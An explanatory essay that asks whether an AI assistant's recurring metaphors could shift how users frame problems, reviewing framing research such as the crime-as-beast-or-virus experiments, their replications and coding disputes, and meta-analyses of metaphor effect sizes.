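# Do an AI assistant's habitual metaphors steer how users frame problems and decisions?

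## What metaphors do, and what it would mean for an assistant's to steer users

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as in "crime is a virus". Linguists call the thing being described the target (crime) and the thing it is compared to the source (a virus). Metaphors are common in ordinary speech and writing, including the answers that AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give about work, health, money and other people. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on how wording changes judgement, reports that across many experiments metaphors were slightly more persuasive than comparable literal language. Psychologists call it a metaphorical framing effect when people judge the same facts differently because of the metaphor used to present them. If an assistant habitually uses one metaphor for a topic, and a great many people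 ask about that topic, these small effects might all run in the same direction.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to handle a dispute with a colleague. Twice this month he has presented her analysis as his own. She has dated emails that show who did the work, and the two of them share a project until March. The assistant might describe the dispute as a battle:

> You're in a fight over credit, so choose your ground. The dated emails are your strongest weapon. You share a project until March, so decide soon whether to strike now or hold your fire.

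Or it might describe a knot:

> Credit for this work has got tangled, so find out where the knot formed. The dated emails will help you trace the thread. You share a project until March, so decide soon whether to start loosening it now or leave it for a while.

Both answers contain the same facts and leave her with the same decision, whether to raise the matter now or wait, but they suggest different courses of action. If she sees the matter as a fight, she might look for allies by copying in her manager, keep a record of his other lapses and confront him in front of witnesses. Admitting that he contributed something would feel like giving ground. If she sees it as a knot, she might want to know how it formed, such as whether he realised she minded and whether anyone ever agreed who would present what. Pulling hard on a knot tightens it, so a formal complaint would seem like a mistake and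 a quiet talk would seem like progress.

Each of these thoughts is an entailment, a conclusion that is true of the source and that a reader carries over to the target. Force does tighten knots, but the answer gives her no reason to believe it would make this colleague worse. Knots also have no culprit, so the metaphor implies that nobody is at fault. If he is taking the credit on purpose, she could lose weeks looking for a misunderstanding that never happened. The battle answer could make an enemy of him if he isn't doing it on purpose.

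### Whether people reason through metaphors

The idea that such comparisons shape what people do, as well as how they talk, comes mostly from *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They held that people's ordinary concepts are largely metaphorical and that everyday phrases reveal those concepts. Researchers call this position conceptual metaphor theory. English speakers, for example, talk of attacking weak points in an argument, defending their claims and shooting down objections. According to Lakoff and Johnson, they also behave accordingly. They treat the other person as an opponent, plan a strategy, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson ask readers to imagine a culture that treats an argument as a dance, in which the participants aim for a balanced and pleasing performance. People there would argue so differently that an outsider might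 not recognise it as arguing.

One entailment can follow from another. Money is a limited resource and limited resources are valuable, so people who think of time as money also talk of running out of it and thank others for giving it. The match is never complete. For example, nobody can get back an hour they spent badly. A metaphor that draws attention to one side of its target also draws it away from the rest, which Lakoff and Johnson call highlighting and hiding. In their example, which fits the dispute at work, someone intent on attack and defence may forget that the other person is giving up time to try to reach mutual understanding.

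The weak point of the theory, as Lakoff and Johnson first set it out, is that it rests mainly on lists of expressions. Such a list shows that English speakers use words from war to talk about arguments, but not that they think of war when they do. "Obligation" comes from a Latin word for binding, as Behavioral Scientist's *The Ubiquity of Metaphor* points out, but hardly anyone who hears it thinks of ropes.

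Keysar and colleagues (2000), in *Conventional language*, took the rival view that people need no mapping from war to understand a stock phrase such as "right on target", because they can know its meaning as they know that of any other word. To test this, they timed people reading short stories line by line. Each story ended with a fresh metaphor, such as "This place is a casino", said of a hospital. If earlier gambling phrases had brought gambling to mind, readers should have read that last line faster. They did so after fresh gambling metaphors, but stock ones gave no reliable advantage over plain language.

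Thibodeau and Durgin (2007), in *Productive figurative communication*, reran the experiment with the same stories and got the same pattern, but they noticed that the last line often didn't follow well from the stock-phrase versions. When they wrote new stories that fitted better, readers took 1,928 milliseconds to read the last line after stock metaphors and 2,102 after plain language. In a further experiment, stock phrases sped up reading only when they shared a source with the last line, so "letting off steam" would prepare a reader for a bursting boiler but not for bared claws.

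Newer work has found similar results. In *Working memory and vocabulary knowledge sustain activation of the literal meaning*, Pissani, Scholman and Demberg (2026) had people read "John is an early bird so he can" and pick the next word from a pair. People were slower to pick the sensible word, "attend", and less likely to pick it at all, when the alternative was "fly" than when it was "cry". The literal meaning of "bird" was evidently still partly active. The effect was stronger in people with larger vocabularies and better working memory, but this difference disappeared when the wrong word didn't fit the grammar.

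So people can still access the source of a familiar metaphor, which counts against the strong form of the rival view. But this falls far short of establishing Lakoff and Johnson's claim. Saving a sixth of a second in reading doesn't show that a metaphor changes decisions, and Thibodeau and Durgin expressly declined to defend the larger theory. They suspect that families of related metaphors exist because they make communication easier, and that people could understand anger perfectly well without the idea of steam.

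A metaphor's effect seems to depend on how familiar it is. Under the "career of metaphor" hypothesis, readers understand a new metaphor by comparing two things, but with long use the phrase acquires its own meaning. Readers can then understand it without thinking of its original source, though they may still draw on that source occasionally, according to *The body in language, the language beyond the body* (2026). Extending a familiar metaphor may revive the comparison. Gentner (1991), in *Metaphors Are (Sometimes) Processed as Generative Domain-Mapping*, reported evidence that extended metaphors can lead readers to map one whole domain onto another, but found that readers seemed to process some conventional metaphors phrase by phrase even when they were extended. The user with the dispute may well read "a fight over credit" as "a disagreement over credit", but the mentions of a weapon and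 held fire in the next two sentences give her more reason to think of war.

### Metaphors, equivalent numbers and literal controls

In the best-known framing experiment, which contains no metaphor, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% took the gamble. The two pairs of options are arithmetically the same, so the reversal came from the wording.

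The battle and knot metaphors are not equivalent in this way. A user who trusts the assistant may reasonably take "fight" to mean that it thinks the colleague is hostile, and if the assistant has grounds for thinking so, it would be telling her something useful. We can't use arithmetic to show that she was wrong to act on it. Comparing the two answers also can't show what effect each one had. If 60% of people who read the battle answer complained formally and 50% of those who read the knot answer did, the battle metaphor might have pushed people towards complaining, the knot metaphor might have held them back, or both.

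Separating these possibilities takes a literal control, a version of the text that gives the same information with the metaphor under test removed:

> You and your colleague disagree about who deserves credit, so decide what to raise first. The dated emails are your best evidence. You share a project until March, so decide soon whether to raise the issue now or wait.

It is hard to write a literal control that means the same thing as the metaphor it replaces. In one of Thibodeau and Durgin's stories, Stan and Jake often argue. The stock-metaphor version calls Stan's position "indefensible" and says Jake can "shoot down" his claims, while the plain version calls Stan's theories "badly reasoned" and says Jake can "contradict" them. Contradicting a claim is arguably less final than shooting it down. Raters scored how closely the different versions of these stories matched in meaning, and the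 average was 6.77 on a nine-point scale, which is better than the 5.60 for the older stories but some way short of identical. The measured effect therefore includes any remaining difference in meaning as well as the effect of the metaphor.

### How researchers state the size of an effect

When people make a choice, the simplest measure of an effect is the difference in percentage points. In the disease experiment, 72% chose certainty under one wording and 22% under the other, a gap of 50 points. If the share of users who complain formally rises from 30% to 33%, the increase is three points, but there are 10% more complaints. Metaphor effects are usually far below 50 points. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment that presented deadlock in the US Congress as either theatre or battle, then offered a remedy to match each metaphor. The matching remedy had an advantage of 13.4 points when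 its wording continued the metaphor and 7.8 points when its wording was plain. Some of the larger figure may reflect a preference for answers that sound like the question, so the smaller one is probably a better measure of how much the metaphor changed people's thinking.

For ratings, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

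The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose users rate their willingness to complain from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If readers of the battle answer average 54 and readers of the literal control average 50, d is 4/20, or 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. Because d has no units, researchers can use it to compare studies that used different scales.

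Flusberg and colleagues cite pooled effect sizes of 0.52 for risky choices like the disease problem and 0.11 for metaphors in political messages. On the scale just described, 0.11 would be a shift of about two points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the metaphor would score higher than a random reader of the comparison text about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the metaphor had no effect. An effect of 0.52 would raise that to about 64. Studies that describe equivalent numbers in different ways are therefore a poor guide to how much a metaphor will do.

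### The four links

The claim that an assistant's metaphors steer its users consists of four smaller claims, all of which must be true.

An assistant's habitual metaphors can steer users only if it has such habits. A metaphor is habitual here if the assistant uses it for a topic far more often than a suitable comparison group of human writers does. If human advisers describe conflict as a battle just as often, the assistant is only passing on the habits of the language. The metaphor also doesn't count as the assistant's habit if it is repeating the words of users who open with "I'm at war with my colleague". The choice of comparison group matters a lot. *Family and Workplace Conflict* (1997) analysed 620 metaphorical expressions for conflict from 169 people with work experience and found that the dominant theme was powerlessness, or "conflict is impotence", rather than battles or knots. The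 themes also varied with the setting of the conflict. However, those people were describing conflict, while an assistant is usually giving advice about it, so answers from mediators or advice columnists would be a closer match.

Next, users have to take up the metaphor's entailments. One could test this by asking readers of each answer to list what they might do. If those who read about a battle mention allies and witnesses no more often than readers of the literal control, they have not taken up the entailments, however quickly they read. Readers can also take up entailments without changing their own opinions. In one experiment that Flusberg and colleagues review, people read about a cancer researcher who imagined her work as either climbing a mountain or solving a puzzle, and they tended to predict that she would work in the way that matched. That was a fair inference about her, since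 the metaphor was her own, but it is weak evidence of how the readers would have approached cancer research themselves.

The third link is a change in the user's own judgement or choice. She might think of recruiting allies and drop the idea at once, because she knows her colleague and the assistant doesn't. Experiments with passages describing crime as a virus or a beast are relevant here, but people wrote those passages, and the readers had no stake in the city described. No published experiment appears to have varied only an assistant's metaphors and then measured what users decided, so for assistants this link is an inference. A study would count against it if the study was large enough to detect a small effect and readers of the metaphor made the same choices as readers of a literal control. A preference that fades before the user acts would also count against it, and Flusberg and colleagues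 note that nobody yet knows how long most framing effects last.

Finally, the changes have to add up across users. Suppose a million people with disputes at work all read the battle answer, and it raises the share who complain formally from 30% to 33%. That makes 30,000 extra complaints, though nobody could detect the effect in a single conversation. If half of them read the knot answer instead, and it lowers the share by three points, the 15,000 extra complaints in one half offset the 15,000 fewer in the other. The total doesn't change, even though thousands of people acted differently. Changes can also cancel when all users read the same metaphor, if some of them react against it. Flusberg and colleagues cite a study in which an anti-immigration message full of violent and dehumanising metaphors made its readers more favourable to immigration.

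## The experiments on crime as a virus or a beast

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports five experiments that are the best-known evidence that a metaphor can change a reader's judgement. Participants in each experiment read a short report that described rising crime in Addison, an invented American city, as either a beast or a virus. Those who read about a beast tended to ask for more policing and punishment than those who read about a virus. A Dutch team later ran four similar experiments and found no such difference. The debate that followed was largely about whether a neighbourhood watch scheme is a form of law enforcement.

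### The 2011 experiments

Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast, to work out what each metaphor ought to imply. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find out where it came from, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. Those who imagined a beast wanted a hunting party or animal control specialists to track it down, then cage or kill it. If readers apply the same reasoning to crime, "virus" should lead them to look for root causes and propose social reform, and "beast" to propose more police and harsher sentences.

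In the first experiment, 485 students read a report that began either "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" or "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison". Further down, crime was either "lurking in" or "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The rest was identical, including the figures, which showed reported crimes rising from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (police, penalties, prisons) and reform (the economy, education, health care, finding the causes). An answer that gave equal weight to both added half a point to each.

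Among people who read about crime described as a beast, 74% chose enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about it described as a virus. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below .05.

In the second experiment, the two versions of the report differed by only one word. The report now began "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or the same sentence with "virus", and 253 people recruited online each read one version. Enforcement was favoured by 71% of beast readers and 54% of virus readers. Many had asked only for more police, which is ambiguous because police can deter crime and work with young people as well as make arrests. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified those answers by what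 each person thought the police were for, the figures fell to 59% and 37%.

The word "beast" seems to matter only when it describes crime. A further experiment tested whether the word brings hunting and cages to mind wherever it appears. In it, 236 new participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without the metaphor, so that it began "Crime is ravaging the city of Addison". Enforcement came to 64% after "beast" and 65% after "virus".

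This third experiment also nearly serves as a literal control, because its readers never saw crime described as a beast or a virus. Their 64% for enforcement falls between the second experiment's 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus", as expected if "beast" pushed people towards enforcement and "virus" away from it. But the two experiments recruited people separately, and neither gap (about seven points for "beast" and ten for "virus") is large enough to rule out chance.

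The last two experiments asked people to pick one topic to investigate before advising the city: education and youth programmes, the economy, the police force, or prisons and punishment. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of beast readers chose police or prisons, against 22% of virus readers. When it was in the last sentence, 31% of beast readers and 36% of virus readers did, a difference well within chance. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think an early metaphor shapes how people understand what follows, while a late one comes after readers have settled on a meaning. For example, a reader with a virus in mind may interpret the statement that Addison's "defense systems have weakened" differently from one with a beast in mind.

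If this is right, a metaphor in the opening line of an assistant's answer should matter more than one in the closing line. The evidence is a single pair of experiments with fewer than 180 people in each. The difference between their results was statistically significant, but the estimate for the late metaphor is too imprecise to rule out an effect of up to nine points in the expected direction.

### Choosing from a list

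People may not choose the first solution that comes to mind once they have seen the alternatives. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore offered people a list of policies. Two counted as enforcement (more street patrols and longer prison sentences) and two as reform (better education with after-school programmes, and welfare programmes with new jobs).

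The researchers first showed 226 people both metaphors side by side and asked which policy a politician using each one would support. 57% matched both metaphors to the expected policies, compared with 33% by guessing. People can evidently see what the metaphors imply when someone points them out.

In three further experiments, 939 people each read the report with only one of the metaphors and chose the policy they thought best. Among those who read the beast version, 42% chose enforcement, compared with 31% of those who read the virus version. The gap was 10, 13 and 11 percentage points in the three experiments, which makes this the most consistent evidence for the effect.

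Two of the three experiments included a fifth policy, to "develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as enforcement because 35 raters had given it an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (all reform) to 100 (all enforcement). That is just past the midpoint, while patrols and prison sentences both scored above 85. Counting it as enforcement made little difference at this stage, because the effect remained when they excluded everyone who picked neighbourhood watch.

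Overall support for enforcement varied far more across the three experiments than the metaphor's effect did. It was 19% in the first, 76% in the second and 39% in the third. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point to the later two experiments' extra enforcement option and more conservative participants. Both would help explain why the first figure is low, but neither explains the 37-point gap between the other two, which offered the same five policies. One difference between those two is that people dragged their choices into a box in one and reordered the list in the other.

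The metaphor also seemed to have no effect on Republicans. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined these results with two of the 2011 experiments, only Democrats and independents consistently leaned towards the policy that matched the metaphor they were given. The researchers suspect that Republicans had firmer views on crime, and that Democrats might resist a metaphor in the same way on an issue they had already made up their minds about.

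### Four experiments that found no effect

The earlier design had no literal control, so Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also doubted that one word alone explained the effect, since the report went on to mention vulnerabilities, weakened defences and a city that had to "regain its strength", which all fit an animal attack or an infection. They therefore wrote a second version without such phrases, in which Addison had been "secure" instead of "in good shape" and needed to "improve its policies". In their first two experiments, they also asked people to rank the five policies both before and after reading, to see whether their opinions changed.

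The first experiment, with 253 people, was in Dutch and described the real city of Almere. The other three described Addison and had American participants, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people included in the analyses. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policies involved enforcement. After reading, the Dutch averages were 1.45 for "beast", 1.45 for "virus" and 1.40 for "problem". In the largest experiment they were 1.05, 1.09 and 1.10. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases.

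People moved towards enforcement after reading either version. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American experiment that asked beforehand, shifts of about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime makes people favour enforcement. That may be true, but they had no group that ranked the policies twice without reading about crime. The question also changed, from policies for the top ten cities in people's own country to policies for one city where crime was rising fast. Someone could want more patrols in that city without having changed their mind about crime in general.

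The first three experiments were too small to be conclusive. Steen and colleagues calculated that each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth. Even in that one, only 350 people read the original report with one of the two metaphors. Of these, 52% of the beast readers and 58% of the virus readers made an enforcement policy their first choice, the reverse of the prediction. This gap could easily be chance if the metaphor made no difference, but it would be very unlikely if the true effect were the 11 points found in 2013.

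### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued that the Dutch team had found no effect because it had sorted the policies by out-of-date opinions. In 2014 they asked 242 new raters to place the five policies on the scale from reform to enforcement. Four scored about the same as before, but neighbourhood watch had dropped from 59 to 37, which put it on the side of reform. The raters also matched neighbourhood watch to the virus more often than to the beast.

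Thibodeau and Boroditsky then combined the 350 people from the largest Dutch-led experiment with 526 from a new experiment of their own. Under the old coding, 54.4% of beast readers and 61.1% of virus readers chose enforcement, a difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. With neighbourhood watch counted as reform, those shares were 34.0% and 29.6%, in the predicted direction.

There are good reasons for the new coding. It rests on the opinions of 242 people who weren't choosing policies for Addison, seven times as many as the old coding used. The policy combines neighbourhood watch with "community outreach", which most people would probably call reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also noted in 2013 that it was more balanced than patrols or prisons. Still, they changed the coding only after the old one produced no effect in someone else's data. Researchers who can choose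 between two codings after seeing the results have two chances of finding what they predicted.

One way round the problem is to look at the five policies without sorting them at all. These are the first choices of the 876 people:

| First choice | "Beast" (423 readers) | "Virus" (453 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Street patrols | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Longer prison sentences | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Education and after-school programmes | 21.7% | 21.0% |
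| Welfare programmes and jobs | 23.9% | 17.9% |
| Neighbourhood watch and outreach | 20.3% | 31.6% |

Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large between the two columns (p = .003), so the metaphor probably did affect what people chose. But nearly all of the reliable difference comes from neighbourhood watch. The figures for prison sentences and education barely differ between the columns. Welfare and jobs, perhaps the clearest example of treating root causes, was more popular among people who read about a beast, which is the opposite of what was predicted. That gap isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing five policies, and it doesn't support the idea that "virus" makes people favour reform.

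The effect disappears without the people who chose neighbourhood watch. Among the remaining readers, 42.7% of those given the beast metaphor and 43.2% of those given the virus metaphor chose enforcement. This test is imperfect because the metaphor seems to have influenced who chose neighbourhood watch. But the effect remained in the 2013 data under the same test, so the two datasets show different patterns. The newer pattern might mean that the virus metaphor makes people think of stopping something that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. This explanation is sensible, but it would need to be tested on new readers.

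The statistics in the reply are also weaker than they look. A direct comparison of the recoded figures, 34.0% and 29.6%, gives a p-value of about .16. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a p-value of .041, from a statistical model that also adjusts for factors such as readers' age, sex and politics. They chose the model by stepwise selection, in which a program adds and removes terms from a long list until it finds the combination that fits best. This makes p-values too low, because the same data are used to choose the model and to test it. The selected model also allows the metaphor to affect men and women differently, so the .041 applies only to women. The estimated effect for men is almost exactly zero.

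The best evidence in the reply is a new experiment that left out neighbourhood watch. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and education reform, and 61.0% of those who read the beast version chose patrols, against 53.4% of those who read the virus version. The reported p-value of .039 comes from testing whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor (patrols for beast, reform for virus), as 54.4% did. But the percentages imply that more people read the beast version, and because both groups preferred patrols, slightly more than half of the answers would have matched even if the metaphor had no effect. Comparing the two groups gives a p-value of about .08, which is modest evidence for the effect and doesn't depend on any disputed coding.

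Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to using "Crime is a problem" as a neutral comparison. They asked 248 people to rate how severe each opening made crime seem, from 0 to 100. "Beast" scored 80 and "virus" 78, but "problem" only 58. "Horrific problem" scored 81, though people considered it much more ordinary wording than either metaphor. Anyone writing a literal control for an assistant's answer could make the same mistake, since removing a battle metaphor may also make a dispute sound less serious. However, the objection doesn't explain why the Dutch team's beast and virus readers also gave similar answers to each other, since that comparison doesn't involve the control.

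### Later tests

Researchers have since tested the two metaphors on German students and in longer texts. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the metaphors also shift the output of language models.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment of 2011. They translated the report and asked 122 people, mostly students, to write their own solutions. Half read a metaphor ("crime is a virus") and half a simile ("crime is like a virus"), which made no overall difference. Of the 115 people who offered a usable suggestion, 30 gave equal weight to reform and enforcement and were excluded from the main analysis. Among the remaining 85, 19 of the 44 who read about a beast chose enforcement (43%), compared with 10 of the 41 who read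 about a virus (24%).

Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, with a p-value of .034 from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The more common two-tailed test would give about .07. When they included the 30 mixed answers and split each into two half points, as in the original study, the gap shrank from 19 points to 13 and the result was not significant.

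The researchers had planned for a sample of about 88 and argued that a very large sample can make coincidental differences look significant. This argument is mistaken because, if there is no real effect, the chance of a significant result is the same at any sample size. A small sample also makes the estimate less precise. A gap of 19 points from 85 people is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about zero to almost 40 points.

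*How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) describes two experiments, one for each metaphor, on whether a longer metaphor influences readers more than a single word does. The experiments had 354 and 361 participants. Each participant read one of five versions of a crime report and then rated how effective various policies would be. The versions used metaphorical expressions in progressively more sentences. The results gave only limited support for a stronger effect. In one experiment, ratings of the policies that matched the metaphor tended to rise as predicted when the analysis controlled for political affiliation. In the other, the only trend was in ratings of policies that didn't match.

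A metaphor may be more persuasive when the proposed solution continues it. Thibodeau (2016), in *Extended Metaphors are the Home Runs of Persuasion*, found that readers of the virus report were even more likely to support social reforms if the reforms were described as "treatments", and that readers of the beast report were even more likely to support harsh enforcement if it was described as "attacking" the problem. "Treating" the virus by hiring more police had no such appeal, so readers weren't just choosing familiar-sounding words. An assistant usually describes a problem and recommends a solution in the same answer, so it could easily extend a metaphor from one to the other.

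None of these experiments settles the dispute over coding, but a preregistered replication could, because the researchers would publish their coding and analysis plans before collecting data. Nobody appears to have published one for the virus and beast report. FORRT's database entry on the 2011 paper, *Metaphors We Think With*, includes only the German replication. The entry lists it as successful based on its abstract, which doesn't mention that the result was not significant under the original coding.

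### Whether readers notice

The researchers on both sides asked people about the metaphor afterwards. In the first 2011 experiment, the students underlined the part of the report that had influenced them most. Only 15 of the 485, or 3%, underlined the metaphor. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone. In the other three experiments that used a metaphor, 7%, 15% and 10% of people pointed to it, and leaving these people out didn't change the results.

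This is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it seems, because a reader asked for the most influential part might name the murder figures while knowing that the opening sentence also had some effect. In 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that people might also cite statistics because they want to appear rational. They therefore tested memory instead, by asking readers to fill in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Just under half could supply the word or something close to it. Of those who remembered the metaphor, 54% chose a policy that matched it, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten it. In 2015, they repeated the analysis with 1,123 people, including some from the Dutch team's data, and again found that remembering the metaphor made no difference.

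Steen and colleagues point out, though, that people may not accurately remember what happened as they read. Someone could notice the word "beast", picture the animal, be swayed by it and forget the word a minute later. The evidence does support the conclusion that people's own reports are unreliable here. If an assistant's metaphors do influence its users, asking them about it would probably miss most of the effect.

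### How large the effect probably is

These are the main comparisons between the two metaphors, with the gap in percentage points. A positive gap means that people who read the beast metaphor favoured enforcement more.

| Experiment | Readers | "Beast" | "Virus" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, own solutions, several metaphorical words | 455 | 73.6% | 56.5% | 17 |
| 2011, own solutions, one word | 246 | 70.8% | 54.1% | 17 |
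| 2013, list of policies, three experiments | 939 | 42% | 31% | 11 |
| 2014 data, list of policies, old coding | 876 | 54.4% | 61.1% | −7 |
| 2014 data, list of policies, new coding | 876 | 34.0% | 29.6% | 4 |
| 2015, patrols or education | 521 | 61.0% | 53.4% | 8 |
| 2016, own solutions, in German | 85 | 43.2% | 24.4% | 19 |

The largest gaps come from experiments in which people wrote down their own solutions. A metaphor may have more influence on which ideas come to mind than on which one people prefer when they see several together. The 2011 experiment on what to investigate is an exception, since it used a list and still had a gap of 18 points. The early results may also have been partly luck. An experiment would need about 1,400 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five points, and none of these came close. When experiments are too small to detect an effect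 reliably, those that reach significance tend to exaggerate it.

It is reasonable to believe that calling crime a beast instead of a virus changes some readers' answers, but by less than the original figures suggest. Combining the 2014 data under the new coding with the choice between patrols and education gives a gap of five or six points, with a margin of error of about five points. Someone who rejects the new coding should be less confident that there is any effect in the predicted direction. As Cohen's d, the four-point gap in the table is about 0.11, while the gap in the first 2011 experiment would be about 0.4.

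Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in 2011 that the metaphor produced larger differences of opinion (18 to 22 points) than those between Democrats and Republicans (about 8 points). That claim no longer holds up. In their 2013 experiments, Republicans chose enforcement more often than other people did, by more than 20 points, about twice the metaphor's effect. By 2015 they put that gap at 10 to 20 points and the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7.

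All of these gaps are between two metaphors that should push readers in opposite directions. An assistant that always used one of them would presumably have a smaller effect compared with plain wording. If "beast" and "virus" contribute equally, the effect might be two or three points, though this is a guess. The only experiments with a literal control found no difference between it and either metaphor, but they had too few participants to detect an effect of that size.

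## How large metaphor effects are across topics, and what makes them larger

Experiments on other topics broadly agree with the later experiments on crime. On average, a metaphor shifts readers' judgements by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with literal wording, and by less when only a few words change. But some metaphors have moved readers about three times as far, many have had no detectable effect, and a few have moved readers away from the view the text was meant to promote.

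### Ninety-one experiments on political issues

The most detailed estimate comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, collected experiments from 2000 to 2017 in which adults read about a political issue and then reported their beliefs, attitudes or intentions. They defined politics broadly, and more than a third of the experiments concerned health or the environment. They also looked for dissertations and conference papers, because experiments that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals. In total, they included 91 experiments with 34,783 participants.

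To be included in the average, an experiment needed a group that read a message without the metaphor. This excluded the 2011 experiments on crime, which compared "beast" with "virus" but not with plain wording. Those experiments couldn't show the effect of either metaphor on its own, so averaging them with the rest would have made no sense.

Brugman and colleagues analysed word-level and concept-level framing separately. Word-level framing changes a few metaphorical words, as in a text that used "under fire", "losing ground" and "casualties" to describe the euro crisis. Concept-level framing organises the whole account around the comparison. For example, news coverage that treats an election as a game concentrates on who is winning, and may use no words from sport.

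| | Experiments | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| Word-level framing | 55 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Concept-level framing | 36 | 0.22 | 0.15 to 0.29 |
| Effect on beliefs | 23 | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.46 |
| Effect on attitudes | 79 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Effect on intentions | 10 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.27 |

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the word-level effect would be less than one point and the concept-level effect would be a little over four points.

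Brugman and colleagues suggest that concept-level framing is more persuasive because the comparison shapes the whole text and gives readers more to reason with. Differences in the texts' content may also explain the result. The researchers classed a concept-level frame as metaphorical by its name, so a "game frame" counted and an "issue frame" didn't. But a story about who is ahead in the polls contains different facts from one about the candidates' policies. If the first story makes readers more cynical about politics, they may be responding to what they learned about tactics. The 0.22 figure therefore probably includes some effects of content as well as metaphor.

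For an assistant, 0.04 is the better estimate of the effect of replacing a few metaphorical words without changing the advice. An answer built entirely around a battle metaphor might have a larger effect, but it would probably also mention different facts and recommend different actions.

A few words can apparently change how people understand a problem while hardly changing what they want done about it. Word-level framing had an effect of 0.27 on beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, but only 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy.

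The evidence on whether metaphors affect intentions is inconclusive, although Brugman and colleagues conclude that they don't. The estimate for intentions is no smaller than the one for attitudes, but it is less precise because only ten experiments measured intentions. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the midpoint of the interval is closer to 0.13 than to 0.10. None of the 91 experiments measured behavior.

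The evidence of publication bias, where positive results are published more often than negative ones, was mixed. Smaller experiments tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small experiments were published only when they showed an effect. Experiments in journals had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those published elsewhere, though that difference could be chance (p = .07). But when the number of missing results was estimated, it came to only one, and the overall effect stayed at 0.11. The pattern of p-values also gave no sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got a significant result. Brugman and colleagues accept that the true effects could be smaller than their estimates.

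Two other meta-analyses, which weren't restricted to politics, report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found an r of .07 for attitude change. Flusberg and colleagues' 2024 review cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Van Stee, which found an r of .09 in studies from 2001 to 2015. They cite no later meta-analysis. With groups of equal size, these correlations equal a d of about 0.14 and 0.18. The agreement is reassuring, although Van Stee's studies probably overlap with those of Brugman and colleagues.

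*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and found that text analyses typically reported strong effects in line with the metaphor, while experiments on readers did so less consistently. This may be partly because the analysts chose more negative and extreme metaphors than the experimenters did. Even so, anyone who reads an assistant's answers and imagines how the metaphors would affect users is likely to overestimate the effect.

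### Plain wording or another metaphor

An experiment on climate change shows that a metaphor's measured effect can depend on what it is compared with. As The Conversation describes it, the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock asked 3,000 Americans to read a short invented news article. One version described a "war against" climate change, another described a "race against" it, and a literal version called it an issue. Those who read about a war saw climate change as more urgent and risky than those who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. Those who read the literal version tended to answer somewhere in between.

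Suppose that willingness to act averaged 54 out of 100 after "war", 51 after the literal version and 49 after "race". The two metaphors would differ by five points, but "war" would have raised willingness by only three points over the literal version. A researcher who compared only "war" with the literal version would measure the effect of "war" correctly but miss that "race" lowered willingness by two points.

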